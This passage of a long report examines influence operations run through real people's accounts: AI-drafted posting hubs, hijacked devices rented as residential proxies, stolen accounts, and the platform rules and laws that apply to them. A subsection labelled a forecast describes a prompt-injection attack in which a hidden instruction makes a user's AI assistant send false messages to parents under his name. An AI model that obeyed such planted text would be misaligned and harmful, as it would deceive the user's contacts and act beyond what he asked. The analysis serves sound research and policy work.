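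Ohlberg describes other Chinese products that come closer. Army Dog lets administrators assign tasks to online commentators, give them talking points and coordinate when and where they comment. Another app offers one-click sharing of favourable material about Xinjiang. Organised commenting in China relies partly on government employees and on volunteers, including a part-time network of 20 million people run through the Communist Youth League. Some systems automate some writing but still depend heavily on human labour and mostly steer discussion inside China. It is less clear how many commentators use their own names.

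### Words of Iron

The most useful field data come from Words of Iron, a website that gave thousands of people the same few replies. A volunteer group of Israeli developers built it after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and its founder described it as a joint initiative with several government offices. DFRLab's *Online tool helps social media accounts amplify pro-Israel messages* (2024) explains how it worked. The site showed users posts to support, with a reply already written, and posts to report. On X, logged-in users only had to press the publish button. Each click raised a user's score until they earned a "Hasbara hero" badge, named after the Hebrew word for Israel's public diplomacy.

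The replies contained the hashtag #wordsofiron, so DFRLab could count them. Over five months, more than 5,000 X accounts used the hashtag over 40,000 times, or about eight times each on average. One account posted over 1,200 copied replies in three days, about 3 percent of the total. Activity peaked on 13 October, the day the tool launched, and then fell quickly.

A monitoring service estimated the hashtag's reach at 1.63 million users. About 98 percent of the posts were replies, which appear under someone else's post, so many of those users may never have seen one. The replies could still have helped spread the posts they answered, because X's formula favours posts with a high predicted chance of drawing replies. The effect of the reporting feature is also hard to establish. The site had listed at least 14 posts by one journalist, and two of them were no longer visible on Facebook, but DFRLab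 could not tell whether the reports were the reason.

Some of the accounts looked suspicious. At least 200 were created after the attack, a few of them minutes apart, and others had not posted for years. That doesn't prove they were fake, since people may join X or return to it during a war. Many others appeared to belong to real users, including Israel's deputy consul in Miami.

Opponents could use the site too. Guy Christensen, a pro-Palestinian influencer whose posts it had often listed for reporting, asked his TikTok followers in December 2023 to report the posts it promoted and support the ones it targeted. Some X users rewrote its replies to support Palestinians instead. Anyone who joins an open hub can also read its instructions, as reporters did when they enrolled with the Moldovan curators.

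DFRLab could measure this largely because the texts were identical. More than 600 accounts posted the same reply word for word, over 1,400 times. If a language model had written each reply separately and left out the hashtag, outsiders would have had much less to count. DFRLab also mentions Project T.R.U.T.H., a tool that supplied users with AI-generated replies, but gives no figures for its use.

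There appears to be no published field study of an app that gives each real supporter an individually written AI post. How many people would be likely to use such an app, and how many their posts would reach, is therefore unknown, and the figures for Act.IL and Words of Iron are only a rough guide. Personalised drafts might attract more users because they are less embarrassing to post than a slogan. To find out, researchers could join such an app, save the drafts it sends and ask a sample of participants to share what they posted.

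### Finding enough supporters

Even when AI writes the drafts, the organiser still has to find people to post them. At Act.IL's May 2019 rate of 28 accounts out of 17,500, an organiser who wanted forty residents to post about the water would need 25,000 registered supporters. Words of Iron attracted users much faster during a national emergency, but couldn't keep them busy for long.

Kunst and colleagues argue that this bottleneck gives campaigns a reason to ask users about the people they know. An app might reward supporters for sharing their contact lists and saying which friends, relatives and neighbours favour the party. The campaign can then match these names with public voter records to learn whom to invite, which supporters already know them, and perhaps which undecided neighbours are worth talking to. An invitation from another parent at the school is also harder to ignore than one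 from a party.

The neighbours haven't agreed to this. A man who has never heard of the app could be in its database as an undecided voter because the woman next door described him as one. Kunst and colleagues cite White's reporting for the practice, but don't say how many contacts any app has collected or how many of them joined.

A campaign could also pay people. The paper cites RentAHuman.ai, a website where people take on tasks that AI directs and pays for. With an AI supervisor, organisers might not need the evening calls that the Moldovan network needed, but they would still have to fund the wages.

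### Relays for an organiser, or a union of small voices

Critics of these apps can accept that every supporter sincerely agrees with every word. Their complaint is about what the posts lead everyone else to believe. A councillor who reads worried posts by 200 residents will probably treat them as 200 separate judgements. If one organiser chose the subject, the argument and the evening, they contain much less information than that. Statisticians have a formula for the loss. When the errors of n people have an average correlation of r with one another, their average opinion is about as reliable as that of

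n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent people. If r is 0.1, 200 residents are worth about 10. If the organiser has led them all into the same mistake, r is 1 and they are worth one. An app raises r, and by varying the words it also hides the signs that r is high.

Kunst and colleagues call a supporter who posts this way a "cognitive proxy", someone who still consents to each post but no longer decides what to say. People who don't use the app may join in if they mistake the posts for the majority view. If they later learn that software wrote their neighbours' pleas, they may stop trusting sincere ones too.

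The opposite view is that these apps help people who would otherwise go unheard. A property developer can buy advertisements, hire lobbyists and pay influencers, while forty residents who oppose its plans post at different times to a few dozen followers each and are barely noticed. If the residents use an app to help them post on the same evening, they pool their influence much as workers do in a trade union. People don't dismiss a union's pay claim just because its members didn't each write part of it. Help with wording is most useful to people who have a clear opinion but write poorly or are using a second language. They may know exactly what they are giving up and think the help is worth it.

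The argument for these hubs is strongest where speaking out is dangerous. The first person to criticise an authoritarian government takes the greatest risk. A hub could release thousands of critical posts at once, too many for the police to pursue every author, and AI could help word them to get past the censors. But the hub might also hold a list of everyone who took part, which the police would badly want. A government could also run its own hub to stage displays of loyalty.

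Supporters of pooling answer the statistical complaint by pointing to petitions. A signature carries some information even though the signer didn't write the text, because it shows that the person cared enough to sign. But a councillor can recognise a petition, and an employer knows when it is bargaining with a union, whereas people reading a post may not know that an app wrote it. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether the posts would still work with a label such as "drafted by the party's app". If they would, organisers have little reason to hide the app, but if they wouldn't, the posts' influence came from looking independent.

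Kunst and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for future research, that AI-written messages from friends may stay persuasive even when readers know AI wrote them. Researchers could test this by having an app label a random half of its drafts as AI-written.

### Four conditions for the union argument

Kunst and colleagues say the empowerment argument holds only if a hub meets four conditions. Poorly funded groups must have access to the technology on much the same terms as rich ones. Participants must be able to see who is behind an instruction, who pays for it and what it is meant to achieve. They must also be able to change the drafts substantially. The organisation that runs the hub must be identifiable and follow the same disclosure rules as others who spend similar sums on politics. Kunst and colleagues conclude that commercial products meet none of these conditions.

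That verdict rests mostly on how companies design and advertise their products, and some known cases fit it better than others. On equal access, the paper argues both that cheap AI writing favours whoever builds a hub first and that it opens the field to small domestic groups. Volunteers launched Words of Iron within a week of the attack, though they had government partners. A rival site, Melon Flood, appeared in January 2024 and had stopped operating by the time DFRLab published its study in June. The software may be within a small group's reach, but a party that already has a list of supporters keeps a large advantage.

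Words of Iron's users had only partial information about who was behind it. The developers' website at first said that they worked closely with the Israeli military and security services, but later versions dropped the statement. People who joined after the change could easily have known less about the organisers than earlier users.

Its users could edit the replies, and its opponents did rewrite them, but hundreds posted the text unchanged. Being able to edit probably matters little when an app gives points for each click. Greenfly advises adding a personal commentary, which comes closer to meeting the third condition if its clients follow the advice.

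Act.IL partly met the fourth, because its founder and several sponsors were publicly known. But its internal documents describe a "no-logo" strategy meant to reach people who would judge the content differently if they knew who made it. They also record $1.1 million in funding for 2017 and 2018.

That strategy shows that a hub could meet all four conditions and still mislead the people it was trying to influence. Kunst and colleagues consider deception about the source perhaps the main moral problem with cyborg propaganda, yet none of the conditions requires supporters to tell readers where a post came from. Disclosure rules might put the organiser's name in a public register, but someone scrolling through a feed wouldn't see it.

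### Who is unaware of what

A supporter who knowingly posts a draft sent by the party is not an unwitting distributor. But approving a post shows only that the person accepted its words. If an app claims to belong to a group of local parents but a foreign operator secretly runs it, supporters can approve every post and still be unwitting, much like the writers at Peace Data.

Personal details can change what a supporter is responsible for. If the app drafts a post saying that the father's daughter fell ill after drinking tap water, and she didn't, he knows the post is false. If he posts it, he is lying himself, whatever he believes about the council.

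Readers are the people most likely to be deceived by posts from an openly partisan app. They may know that a father who posts a complaint is real and votes for the party, but not that the party's software chose his subject and drafted his post. Some readers will pass the story on. A woman who sees five neighbours post differently worded worries about the water may write a post herself without having heard of the app. She becomes an unwitting distributor, even if all five neighbours knew they were spreading the party's message. An investigator who examined her account would find a real person, her own words and no connection to the party.

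## What hijacked devices contribute

A man whose television relays an operator's traffic may be asleep while it happens, unlike the woman who decided to write about the water after reading her neighbours' posts. His devices could give the operator a home internet address, a way into his accounts, or software that posts in his name. Each needs its own evidence, because an operator can have any one without the others.

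| What the operator gets | What readers see | What would prove political use |
|---|---|---|
| A home internet address | An invented person | Login records linking an operation's accounts to known proxies |
| Access to the owner's account | The owner's name, history and contacts | An owner who denies the posts, and signs of an intrusion |
| Software that posts for the owner | The same, perhaps in the owner's style | A record of what made the software post |

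### How a television joins a proxy network

A company that sells access to residential proxies sends each customer's request through its own server, then through a television or phone in someone else's home, to the website. Some device owners agree to this. The FBI's public warning *Evading Residential Proxy Networks* (March 2026) describes apps that offer people money for their spare bandwidth. The pay is low. *Shining Light into the Tunnel* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) studied three such services, one of which paid owners $0.10 per gigabyte and charged its customers $1. The FBI adds that people who sign up often don't realise that criminals will use their connection.

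Other owners agree to share their connections without knowing it. Proxy companies pay app developers to include their code, and users accept it with the app's terms and conditions. Free VPN services may hide the arrangement in terms that few people read. *How residential proxy networks are hiding hackers in your home* (Whittaker, 2026) also lists browser extensions, pirated games and cheap digital picture frames among the products that share people's connections.

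Some owners have no choice about sharing their internet connections with strangers. On 2 November 2026, Google announced that it and its partners had dismantled a network of more than 1.3 million television boxes that came with malicious software. According to Krebs (2026), in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies*, the manufacturer had found a way to load the software as soon as the owner first switched the box on. People buy similar boxes mainly because influencers on TikTok and other networks praise them for offering hundreds of pirated channels, and these buyers also end up sharing their connections.

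Even people with good reason to be careful can have their devices enrolled in a proxy network. Krebs (2026) reports in *Want to Rent an Internet Address at the White House?* that the security firm Layer3 Intel saw proxy traffic leave the White House's network 236 times between 5 October and 3 November 2026. Another firm traced the activity it saw there to a proxy program that often comes with free apps.

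Nobody knows how many homes are involved. Muncaster (2026), in *Twenty Million US IP Connections Used by Proxy Services*, reports an estimate by the Digital Citizens Alliance, an advocacy group, but it counts connections rather than households. Huang and colleagues collected 2.1 million proxy addresses and found only 12 percent of them in earlier collections, partly because internet providers keep reassigning addresses. Counting addresses over several months could therefore count the same home many times.

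### Why platforms trust a home address

A platform can block a data centre that sends it a flood of fake accounts, but it can't treat homes the same way. Jake Gold, an engineer who helped launch the social network Bluesky, explains in *Residential Proxies Are a National Security Threat* (2026) that a company that blocked American household addresses would also cut off many of its real users.

The FBI says that proxy customers can choose an IP address by country, state and city. The operator in the water story could therefore make forty accounts run from one foreign office look like forty local households. An account that connected through the father's television would have his IP address but not his name or friends.

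The father may still be harmed, because his IP address could appear in records of the operator's activity and his own traffic may look suspicious to the sites he visits. An investigator who relied on the address alone would trace the activity to his home.

The FBI includes the creation of fake social media, shopping and email accounts in a general list of criminal uses of residential proxies. This is the most direct official statement that proxies help with something an influence operation needs, but the FBI doesn't estimate how many of the social media accounts post about politics.

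### Counting attackers instead of posts

The largest figures come from Google's actions against two proxy networks. In January 2026 the company went to court to seize domains belonging to IPIDEA, which Reuters' *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026) calls one of the world's largest such networks. Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* quotes Google as saying it saw more than 550 threat groups using IPIDEA's addresses in one week that month. They included groups from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia.

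According to SecurityBrief Asia's *Google disrupts IPIDEA's global hijacked device network* (2026), Google also said that the groups using the network included some involved in crime, espionage and information operations, a term that covers influence operations. This is good evidence that some influence operators have used residential proxies. However, the figure of 550 combines groups with all motives. Google's examples of their activities were breaking into organisations' systems and password spraying, in which attackers try common passwords on many accounts.

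On 2 July, Google acted with the FBI and others against a second network, NetNut. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) estimates that NetNut included at least 2 million devices and reports 316 clusters of threat activity on it in one week of June. It lists criminal and espionage groups among the users but does not mention influence operations.

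These numbers don't show that millions of hijacked televisions are spreading disinformation. A group counts once whether it logged in to one account or sent ten million posts, and most known uses of the devices have nothing to do with politics. Krebs (2026), in *‘Popa’ Botnet Linked to Publicly-Traded Israeli Firm*, links the traffic on NetNut's devices to advertising fraud, account takeovers and the mass copying of data from websites.

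The size of a network is also a poor guide to its political use because influence operations need so few addresses. If each of the forty accounts in the water story had its own home IP address, they would use 0.002 percent of NetNut's 2 million devices. For the same reason, removing millions of devices may barely affect a small operation. After the IPIDEA action, Google noticed that proxy companies that lose their own devices buy capacity from competitors, so the operation could probably still buy forty addresses.

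Gold goes much further and calls American residential proxies "the major source of social media manipulation and spam". He gives no figures. His experience is a reason to take the claim seriously, but ranking proxies against other sources would require data from several platforms.

#### What passed through the proxies

Huang and colleagues came closer to measuring what proxies carry. They joined the three bandwidth-sharing services, using internet connections in the United States and China, and recorded 3.3 terabytes of proxy traffic in 116 million connections between June and December 2022. Of the 1,000 most visited web addresses, 328 belonged to shopping sites and 219 to business and consumer services. The researchers also found spam addressed to 2.29 million recipients.

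Social networks were also among the popular destinations. Nearly all of the web traffic was encrypted, though, so the researchers could see which sites customers connected to but not what they did there. A customer connecting to a social network could have been opening a fake account, copying people's profiles or posting about an election.

Political use could matter even if it takes up little traffic. In the spam figures, outgoing email made up only about half a percent of the data but was aimed at more than two million people, and short political posts would also need very little data. The recordings are four years old and come from services that people join voluntarily, so networks of hijacked television boxes may carry a different mix of traffic.

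Platforms could settle much of this with records they already hold. When a platform removes an influence operation, it could check how many of the accounts had logged in through known proxy addresses, and do the same for a random sample of ordinary accounts. The comparison is needed because genuine users also live in homes with infected televisions. If 60 percent of the operation's accounts had used such addresses and 2 percent of ordinary accounts had, the operation was almost certainly renting proxies. The platform would still have to count the posts and their views to find out how much disinformation had passed through people's homes.

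### Political posts from stolen accounts

The evidence about stolen accounts is more direct, because the posts are visible and the account owners can deny writing them. Researchers have known about the tactic for years, and *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025), a review, lists hacked and stolen accounts among the tools such campaigns use. The clearest recent case began in April 2026, when a Russian operation started posting from hundreds of real people's Bluesky accounts.

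One hijacked account belonged to Ben Gilbert, an economist at the Colorado School of Mines who rarely posts. According to The Star's *Bluesky says Kremlin is hacking its platform to spread propaganda* (2026), which reprints a New York Times article, his account posted a fake news video blaming France's support for Ukraine for a shortage of police staff. He found out when the Times contacted him. Pamela Wood, a political reporter in Baltimore, was on holiday when her account posted a video linking Ukraine to the man accused of trying to assassinate President Trump. Bluesky then suspended her account.

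Researchers at Clemson University attributed the campaign to the Social Design Agency, a company in Moscow. They consider it part of Matryoshka, an operation known for imitating news organisations. Darren Linvill said he had never personally seen Russia use hacked accounts on this scale.

Gilbert and Wood spread the posts unwittingly, but their names did not bring the operation much of an audience. In Arab News' *Bluesky accounts hijacked in pro-Russia propaganda campaign* (2026), Bluesky says that most of the accounts were old and dormant and that the posts averaged 50 views before it took them down. Joseph Bodnar of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which tracks Russian disinformation, said that sophistication is not the same as impact.

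Bluesky removed up to about 2,000 posts. If each got 50 views, the total would be 100,000, less than a seventh of the views that Lord Bebo's single thread about Cartier drew on X. The comparison is harsh because X has roughly 14 times as many users, but reaching even that total took hundreds of stolen accounts. When an account has been inactive for two years, its owner's friends may no longer be looking for its posts.

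Views may also be the wrong measure for Matryoshka, whose operators seem to want fact-checkers to debunk its claims and so spread them further. Russian outlets then cite the fakes as if they came from the West. The hijackings themselves led to an article about the operation in The New York Times.

It isn't known whether a stolen name makes a false story more persuasive. Bluesky could start to find out by checking whether the stolen accounts drew more views and reposts per follower than the new fake accounts the same operation created. According to Digital Today, Bluesky usually removes such accounts within hours of their first post, so a difference may have little time to appear.

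#### Passwords, not televisions

The Bluesky case is strong evidence that stolen accounts are used for political purposes, but it provides almost no evidence about hijacked devices, because Bluesky thinks the operators probably used passwords leaked from other companies. Someone who reuses a password can lose an account this way even if none of their devices has been hijacked.

The two methods can work together. The FBI warns that a criminal with a stolen password can log in through a proxy near the victim, which makes a location alert less likely. An influence operator could do the same with a stolen social media account. But the Arab News and The Star reports mention no proxies, so there is no good reason to assume the Bluesky hijackers used them.

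Google warns that attackers can use a proxy device to reach other devices on the same home network. Krebs describes a network called Kimwolf that did this, spreading to millions of television boxes through weaknesses in proxy services. Its controllers used the boxes to overwhelm websites with traffic, which requires no access to anyone's social media. Attackers could also use an infected television to reach the owner's phone and post political messages from accounts already open there, but this is a forecast.

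Attackers can obtain real accounts in bulk. A hack reported in June 2026 affected more than 20,000 Instagram users, and Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram hack impacted more than 20K users*, connects it to wider weaknesses in AI. Like the proxy figures, this is evidence about supply and doesn't show that anyone used the accounts for politics.

### Software that posts for the owner

An intruder who wants to keep using an account has to avoid alarming its owner. *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2019) describes how sellers of fake Twitter trends in Turkey managed this for years. The sellers' software made many accounts post the same keyword at almost the same moment, then deleted the posts within minutes. Twitter still counted the deleted posts when it listed trending topics. The owners kept using their accounts, usually without seeing these posts.

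To find out how people became involved, the researchers created an account and signed it up for a scheme that promised free followers and collected users' passwords. Over the next six months, the account posted 563 tweets that the researchers hadn't written. They also examined 1,031 of the accounts involved in the attacks and found that 486 appeared to belong to real people who wrote original tweets and talked to others. The researchers suspect that most or all of these 486 accounts had been compromised.

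Contradictory political posts revealed that some of the accounts had been hijacked. In this group, 104 accounts had openly used slogans of the Turkish opposition, but 43 accounts had also posted and deleted a hashtag declaring love for President Erdoğan. The researchers reached 13 owners through other channels. Some did not know that someone else was using their account. Others knew but felt helpless or thought the problem too small to deal with, so they were not fully unwitting.

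The attackers used the accounts to push keywords into the trending list, not to reach the owners' friends, who would rarely have seen posts that vanished so quickly. In 2019 they pushed 6,566 different keywords into the list, of which 802, or 12 percent, concerned parties, candidates or other political matters. Far more were advertisements, mostly for betting sites. One group of accounts promoted 80 keywords for the ruling party and 80 for its main rival, so the people controlling it were probably selling to both sides.

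Real users sometimes went on to spread what the attacks had promoted. In the 2019 rerun of Istanbul's mayoral election, one of these attacks got a slogan for the opposition candidate onto the list, and popular accounts then adopted it. Some of the people who joined in were presumably sincere supporters who did not know how the slogan had come to their attention.

State-linked operations also use posting software. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026) finds groups of accounts that posted in sync through commercial social media management tools, and two unrelated campaigns that used the same tool. The operations ran these accounts themselves, so the finding confirms that they automate their posting but doesn't show whether they take over other people's software.

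#### AI assistants as distributors: a forecast

The Turkish software could only post prepared text. An AI assistant with permission to read its owner's messages and write replies could do much more. The rest of this subsection is a forecast of how an operator might exploit one.

Suppose the father has an assistant that answers routine messages in the parents' group. An attacker might hide an instruction in a web page or message that the assistant will process, because language models can follow instructions in such text as if they came from the user. The assistant might then tell the other parents that the family's water has smelled odd all week. The message would arrive under the father's name and in his usual style, to people who know him.

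The assistant could also spread the forged laboratory report without being attacked. If the father asks it to pass on local news that parents should know about, it might find the report and share it. The operator would then gain a distributor just by publishing a convincing fake, much as it does when the father shares the story himself.

This may be harder than it sounds. Many people will want to approve messages before an assistant sends them, though owners who approve fifty a day may stop reading them. A parent who gets an odd message can ask the father about it the next morning. The company behind an assistant could fix a weakness for all its users at once, whereas the makers of cheap television boxes may have no interest in fixing anything.

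To confirm a case, an investigator would need the assistant's records, including what it read just before it posted and whether the owner approved the message. Without those records, a post triggered by an attacker would look the same as one the owner had asked for. The owner's denial would not be enough, since anyone who regretted a post could blame the assistant.

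## Detection and law when the account is real

When a platform removes one of the forty accounts behind the water story, it enforces a rule about identity. It doesn't have to decide whether the tap water is safe, and it doesn't silence any resident, because the person on the profile doesn't exist. If the platform deletes the father's post, it stops a real voter from criticising his council shortly before an election, even though being wrong about the water is usually legal.

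Facebook built its policy on this difference. Nathaniel Gleicher (2019), then the company's head of cybersecurity policy, wrote in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* that manipulation campaigns mostly share material that nobody can prove false, and that Facebook would accept as ordinary political speech if genuine users posted it. His argument justifies removing fake accounts without judging what they post, but it also implies that the same words are acceptable when the father posts them.

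Real people can still mislead their readers. The father believes the story and hides nothing. A student who takes money to post about the water on her own account hides the payment. A retired engineer who posts a draft from his party's app doesn't say that the party chose the subject and software wrote the words. A correction would address the father's post, and disclosure would address much of what is wrong with the other two. Deleting any of the posts would also remove an opinion that its author may sincerely hold.

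### What detectors can find

Rogers and Righetti (2025), in *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Facebook?*, searched data from October 2023 to July 2024 for accounts that repeatedly shared the same links within a minute of one another. They kept only the most tightly coordinated accounts, which had done this with at least 23 links. That left 59 Pages and 684 groups in 19 networks. Although the search started from accounts known for sharing false or misleading content, most of the networks consisted of news publishers, political activists, advertisers and scammers. One network was an influence operation made up of anonymous Czech Pages.

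The Czech Pages and the news publishers had the same sharing pattern, in which every member shared everything. Timing can therefore show that accounts work together, but someone still has to find out who runs them and whether those people are hiding it. Thiele, Milzner and colleagues note in *Attributing coordinated social media manipulation* (2025) that researchers have paid little attention to that problem.

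Networks of real people can also avoid a timing test. The Moldovan curators sent some groups the same assignment two or three days apart. A hub that writes a different post for each supporter also doesn't have to give them all the same link.

Detecting AI-written text doesn't solve this. Kunst and colleagues point out that small edits can destroy a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made, and that people can use freely available models that don't add one. A platform could block pasting or monitor typing rhythm, but that would penalise people who use AI because they have a disability or are writing in a second language. Even a perfect detector would show only that software wrote the engineer's post, and he might have asked a chatbot for help on his own initiative.

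### Has Meta narrowed its definition?

Meta's broad definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour goes back at least to October 2018, when Gleicher and Rodriguez used it in *Removing Additional Inauthentic Activity from Facebook*. The definition didn't require fake accounts, so a literal reading could cover real supporters who conceal that a hub directs them.

A year later, Gleicher's policy update made fake accounts the main test for domestic campaigns. If fake accounts were central to a campaign, Facebook would remove every account directly involved, including real ones. Spam and fake engagement that didn't depend on fake accounts went into a separate category, where the penalty could be as mild as a warning. Facebook's *December 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) added that the operators must be trying to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal.

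The fake-account test protects people like the father. According to CJR's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* (2021), Facebook's investigators had seen real people unwittingly post memes that influence operators had made, so the company did not treat content as reliable evidence of an operation. But CJR also describes a leaked internal report, which concluded that the focus on fake accounts had kept Facebook from acting against real people in the movement that preceded the attack on the US Congress on 6 January 2021. Robertson's *Facebook will treat coordinated rule breakers using real accounts like troll farms* reports that the company extended its methods later that year to networks of real accounts that broke its other rules.

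Rogers and Righetti argue that Meta has narrowed the definition by shifting its emphasis from "people or organisations" to "adversarial threat actors", a phrase it has used since 2022. Their main example is a group of Facebook Pages with grassroots-sounding names that promoted the Daily Wire, a conservative American news site, without revealing their connection to it. They think the earlier definition would have covered some networks that the later one does not.

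The wording supports them, but it doesn't reliably show what Meta removed. The journalist Judd Legum was already reporting in 2019 that Facebook allowed the Daily Wire's network to break its rules. Much of the narrowing also happened before the word "adversarial" appeared, when Facebook made fake accounts the main test.

The version of Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy online in November 2026 covers "particularly sophisticated" deception in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to avoid detection or appear authentic. It no longer requires them to be trying to manipulate public debate. But it has dropped its explicit bans on misleading users about how popular content is or who controls a Page, although other Meta rules may cover such conduct. If operators take over a genuine community, Meta says it may remove the operators and leave uninvolved members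 alone.

Under this policy, the father has done nothing wrong. The student and the engineer probably haven't either, unless false identities are central to the campaign they are helping.

### Different lines at X and TikTok

X's *Authenticity* (2025) policy expressly allows people to coordinate "authentically" in support of a cause. It forbids them to trade likes, replies or reposts, or to pay others to inflate those numbers. Requiring the InfoLeaders to like one another's posts would break this rule. An app that rewards supporters for replying to a journalist might break it too, but one that rewards them for posting original posts might not, even if the app supplies the full text.

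X also restricts sharing images out of context in ways that could cause widespread confusion or affect public safety. The photograph of brown water from another country might fall under this rule, but the policy permits "non-deceptive" sharing, and the father believes the photograph is real.

TikTok's *Integrity and Authenticity* (2023), since replaced, was broader. It defined a covert influence operation as an attempt to sway public opinion while misleading people about an account's identity, origin, location, popularity or purpose. That definition didn't require a fake account, so it could arguably have covered the student. The same rules banned seriously harmful misinformation, such as a false claim that a place had run out of water, whatever the poster's intent. TikTok could therefore remove a post even if the person who shared it believed it.

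*Fake Engagement and Deceptive Behavior Prohibition* (2026), from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a shorter TikTok rule from July 2026 against accounts that "mislead or try to manipulate our platform". TikTok's latest guidelines took effect on 24 September, but the changes listed in ConductAtlas' *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Influence Operations Prohibition* (2026) concern regulated goods, so the rule on deceptive accounts may be the same.

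In 2023 TikTok banned paying creators to support or oppose a candidate. The script that Romanian influencers read in 2024 named no candidate, so a moderator would have struggled to apply the ban to it. The Mozilla Foundation found TikTok influencers posting political messages despite having clear paid relationships with political groups.

### What the law covers

Kunst and colleagues argue that existing laws leave a gap when real people post AI-written messages under central direction. The table is based on their reading of four laws.

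| Law | What it does | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Makes AI providers mark generated output, and makes those who use AI disclose some published text | Text that a person has reviewed, and who directed a campaign |
| EU Digital Services Act | Makes very large platforms assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate | Direct duties for coordination hubs |
| EU Regulation 2024/900 | Sets transparency and targeting rules for political advertising | A full test for when many people's posts form one campaign |
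| US Section 230 | Protects platforms from liability for what users post | Any means of dealing with organised campaigns by real users |

The AI Act requires disclosure of AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless the text has had human editorial review. Kunst and colleagues think a hub could use this exemption by having people approve its drafts, though a regulator might not accept two taps on a phone as editorial review. Their reading is largely a prediction, since they describe the Act's transparency duties for general-purpose AI as only now coming fully into force. Even if a message were labelled "written by AI", readers would not learn from the label that the engineer's party had sent similar drafts to 5,000 people.

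Rogers and Righetti note that EU law leaves platforms to decide how to detect coordinated inauthentic behaviour. TikTok says the EU's code of practice on disinformation has operated under the Digital Services Act since July 2025. The company also says it removed more than 98 percent of videos violating its integrity rules before anyone reported them. That percentage can only include violations TikTok knows about, so it doesn't show how many paid or directed posts the company missed.

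The political advertising regulation fits the student's case best, because someone has paid for her message. Most of its provisions have applied since October 2025, according to Kunst and colleagues. They say it partly covers messages spread through automated systems or third parties, but that Europe still lacks a complete legal test for coordination.

Section 230 protection depends on whether the platform or someone else supplied the content, so Kunst and colleagues' claim that it depends on a distinction between humans and bots is doubtful. A hub that writes its users' posts might therefore find it harder to qualify for the protection than a platform that only hosts them.

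European data protection law could protect neighbours whose names supporters give to an app, but Kunst and colleagues say regulators have not yet enforced it against political coordination platforms.

### Registering coordination hubs

Kunst and colleagues want to regulate the organisations behind the posts rather than the people who publish them. They accept that nobody has settled how persuasive such campaigns are, but argue that there is enough reason to act because the old barriers to running them undetected are gone. While the harm remains unmeasured, the case for disclosure is stronger than the case for bans or heavy fines, because disclosure does little harm if the danger proves small.

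Disclosure is the aim of their first proposal. Commercial hubs would register as political action committees, American organisations that raise and spend money on elections and must report their finances, or as the equivalent elsewhere. A hub would have to register if it met three conditions:

- its software writes, largely drafts or selects what users post;
- it ties users to a central instruction that sets the content, timing and targets;
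- a political client pays it to organise the posting.

The test adapts one that the US Federal Election Commission uses to decide when outside spending is coordinated with a campaign. Supporters would not have to register.

The rule would also affect ordinary campaigning, because campaigns have always told supporters what to say. The researcher Shannon McGregor, quoted in CJR, calls enlisting them in coordinated social media efforts "a routine campaign practice". If a council candidate rented a cheap app that drafts posts for twenty volunteers, the app's owner would have to register, and might respond by raising prices or turning small campaigns away. A rich party that built its own app could escape the third condition, because no client would be paying for the service, and so might a volunteer project such as Words of Iron. Removing the payment condition would close that gap, but the rule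 could then cover a residents' group whose organiser shares ChatGPT drafts in a group chat. A minimum level of spending would exempt the residents, but also some cheap, effective hubs.

Governments could also abuse a register by using it to find and silence organisations that help citizens criticise the authorities. Kunst and colleagues don't expect domestic regulation to work under authoritarian governments.

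A foreign operator posing as a parents' group would probably not register truthfully. A registration requirement would still help, because investigators could pursue the false filing without judging anyone's posts. Kunst and colleagues expect deadlock at the US election commission and consider state disclosure laws more realistic.

### Giving researchers more data

The second proposal builds on Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, which gives researchers a right to request data from very large platforms. According to Kunst and colleagues, the right to public data has applied since 2023. EU rules for access to non-public data followed in July 2025, and the portal for requests opened that October. Kunst and colleagues cite evaluations showing that platforms have delayed or refused requests for public data.

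The paper also describes a circular problem in which researchers must request specific data and show that they need it, but may not know what a platform holds until they have seen it. It therefore proposes a guaranteed minimum set of data that includes the timing of posts, the connections between accounts and groups of similar messages.

The same records could expose ordinary people. A map of who posted what, when and with whom would help a hostile government find dissidents as well as help a researcher find a hidden hub. Replacing names with codes gives limited protection, because anyone can search for the text of a public post and see who wrote it. Researchers could work on the platform's secure systems and export only totals, but they would then depend on the company they were checking.

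American law makes compulsory disclosure harder. California required platforms to report how they handled certain categories of content, and a federal appeals court ruled against those provisions in September 2024. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) leaves those sections out for that reason. The ruling didn't concern researchers' access to data, but a US version of Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act could face a similar challenge.

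### Penalising amplification

Kunst and colleagues also propose international standards that would make platforms look for coordinated AI-written content and limit its spread. Platforms would at first only report the risks, but could later face fines if their recommendation systems rewarded engagement regardless of signs of coordination. The threshold gate that Li and Gao tested uses only predicted reactions, so it doesn't need to detect coordination but can't target it either.

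A platform would need a very accurate detector to avoid suppressing genuine protest. Suppose 1,000 political topics surge in a year, and hubs direct 20 of them. A detector that catches 90 percent of the directed surges and wrongly flags 5 percent of the genuine ones would flag 18 directed surges and 49 genuine ones. Nearly three-quarters of the flagged surges would be genuine. A company that faced fines for missing campaigns, but none for wrongly suppressing protests, would have a reason to accept that error rate.

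A government that dislikes a protest could demand that platforms treat it as coordinated, and it often would be, because people have to agree on when and where to meet. Political opponents could exploit the rule by flooding a sincere post with obviously scripted support so that the platform demotes it. Kunst and colleagues acknowledge that regulators would need a definition that spares legitimate viral posts, so they propose starting with reporting. Until someone produces a detector that works on real accounts, the case for the reporting is much stronger than the case for the fines.

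The paper also suggests that platforms limit how quickly people can approve and post AI-generated text. That would slow a supporter who approves thirty drafts in a row, but barely affect a hub that asks each of 5,000 people for one post a day.

### What outsiders can still check

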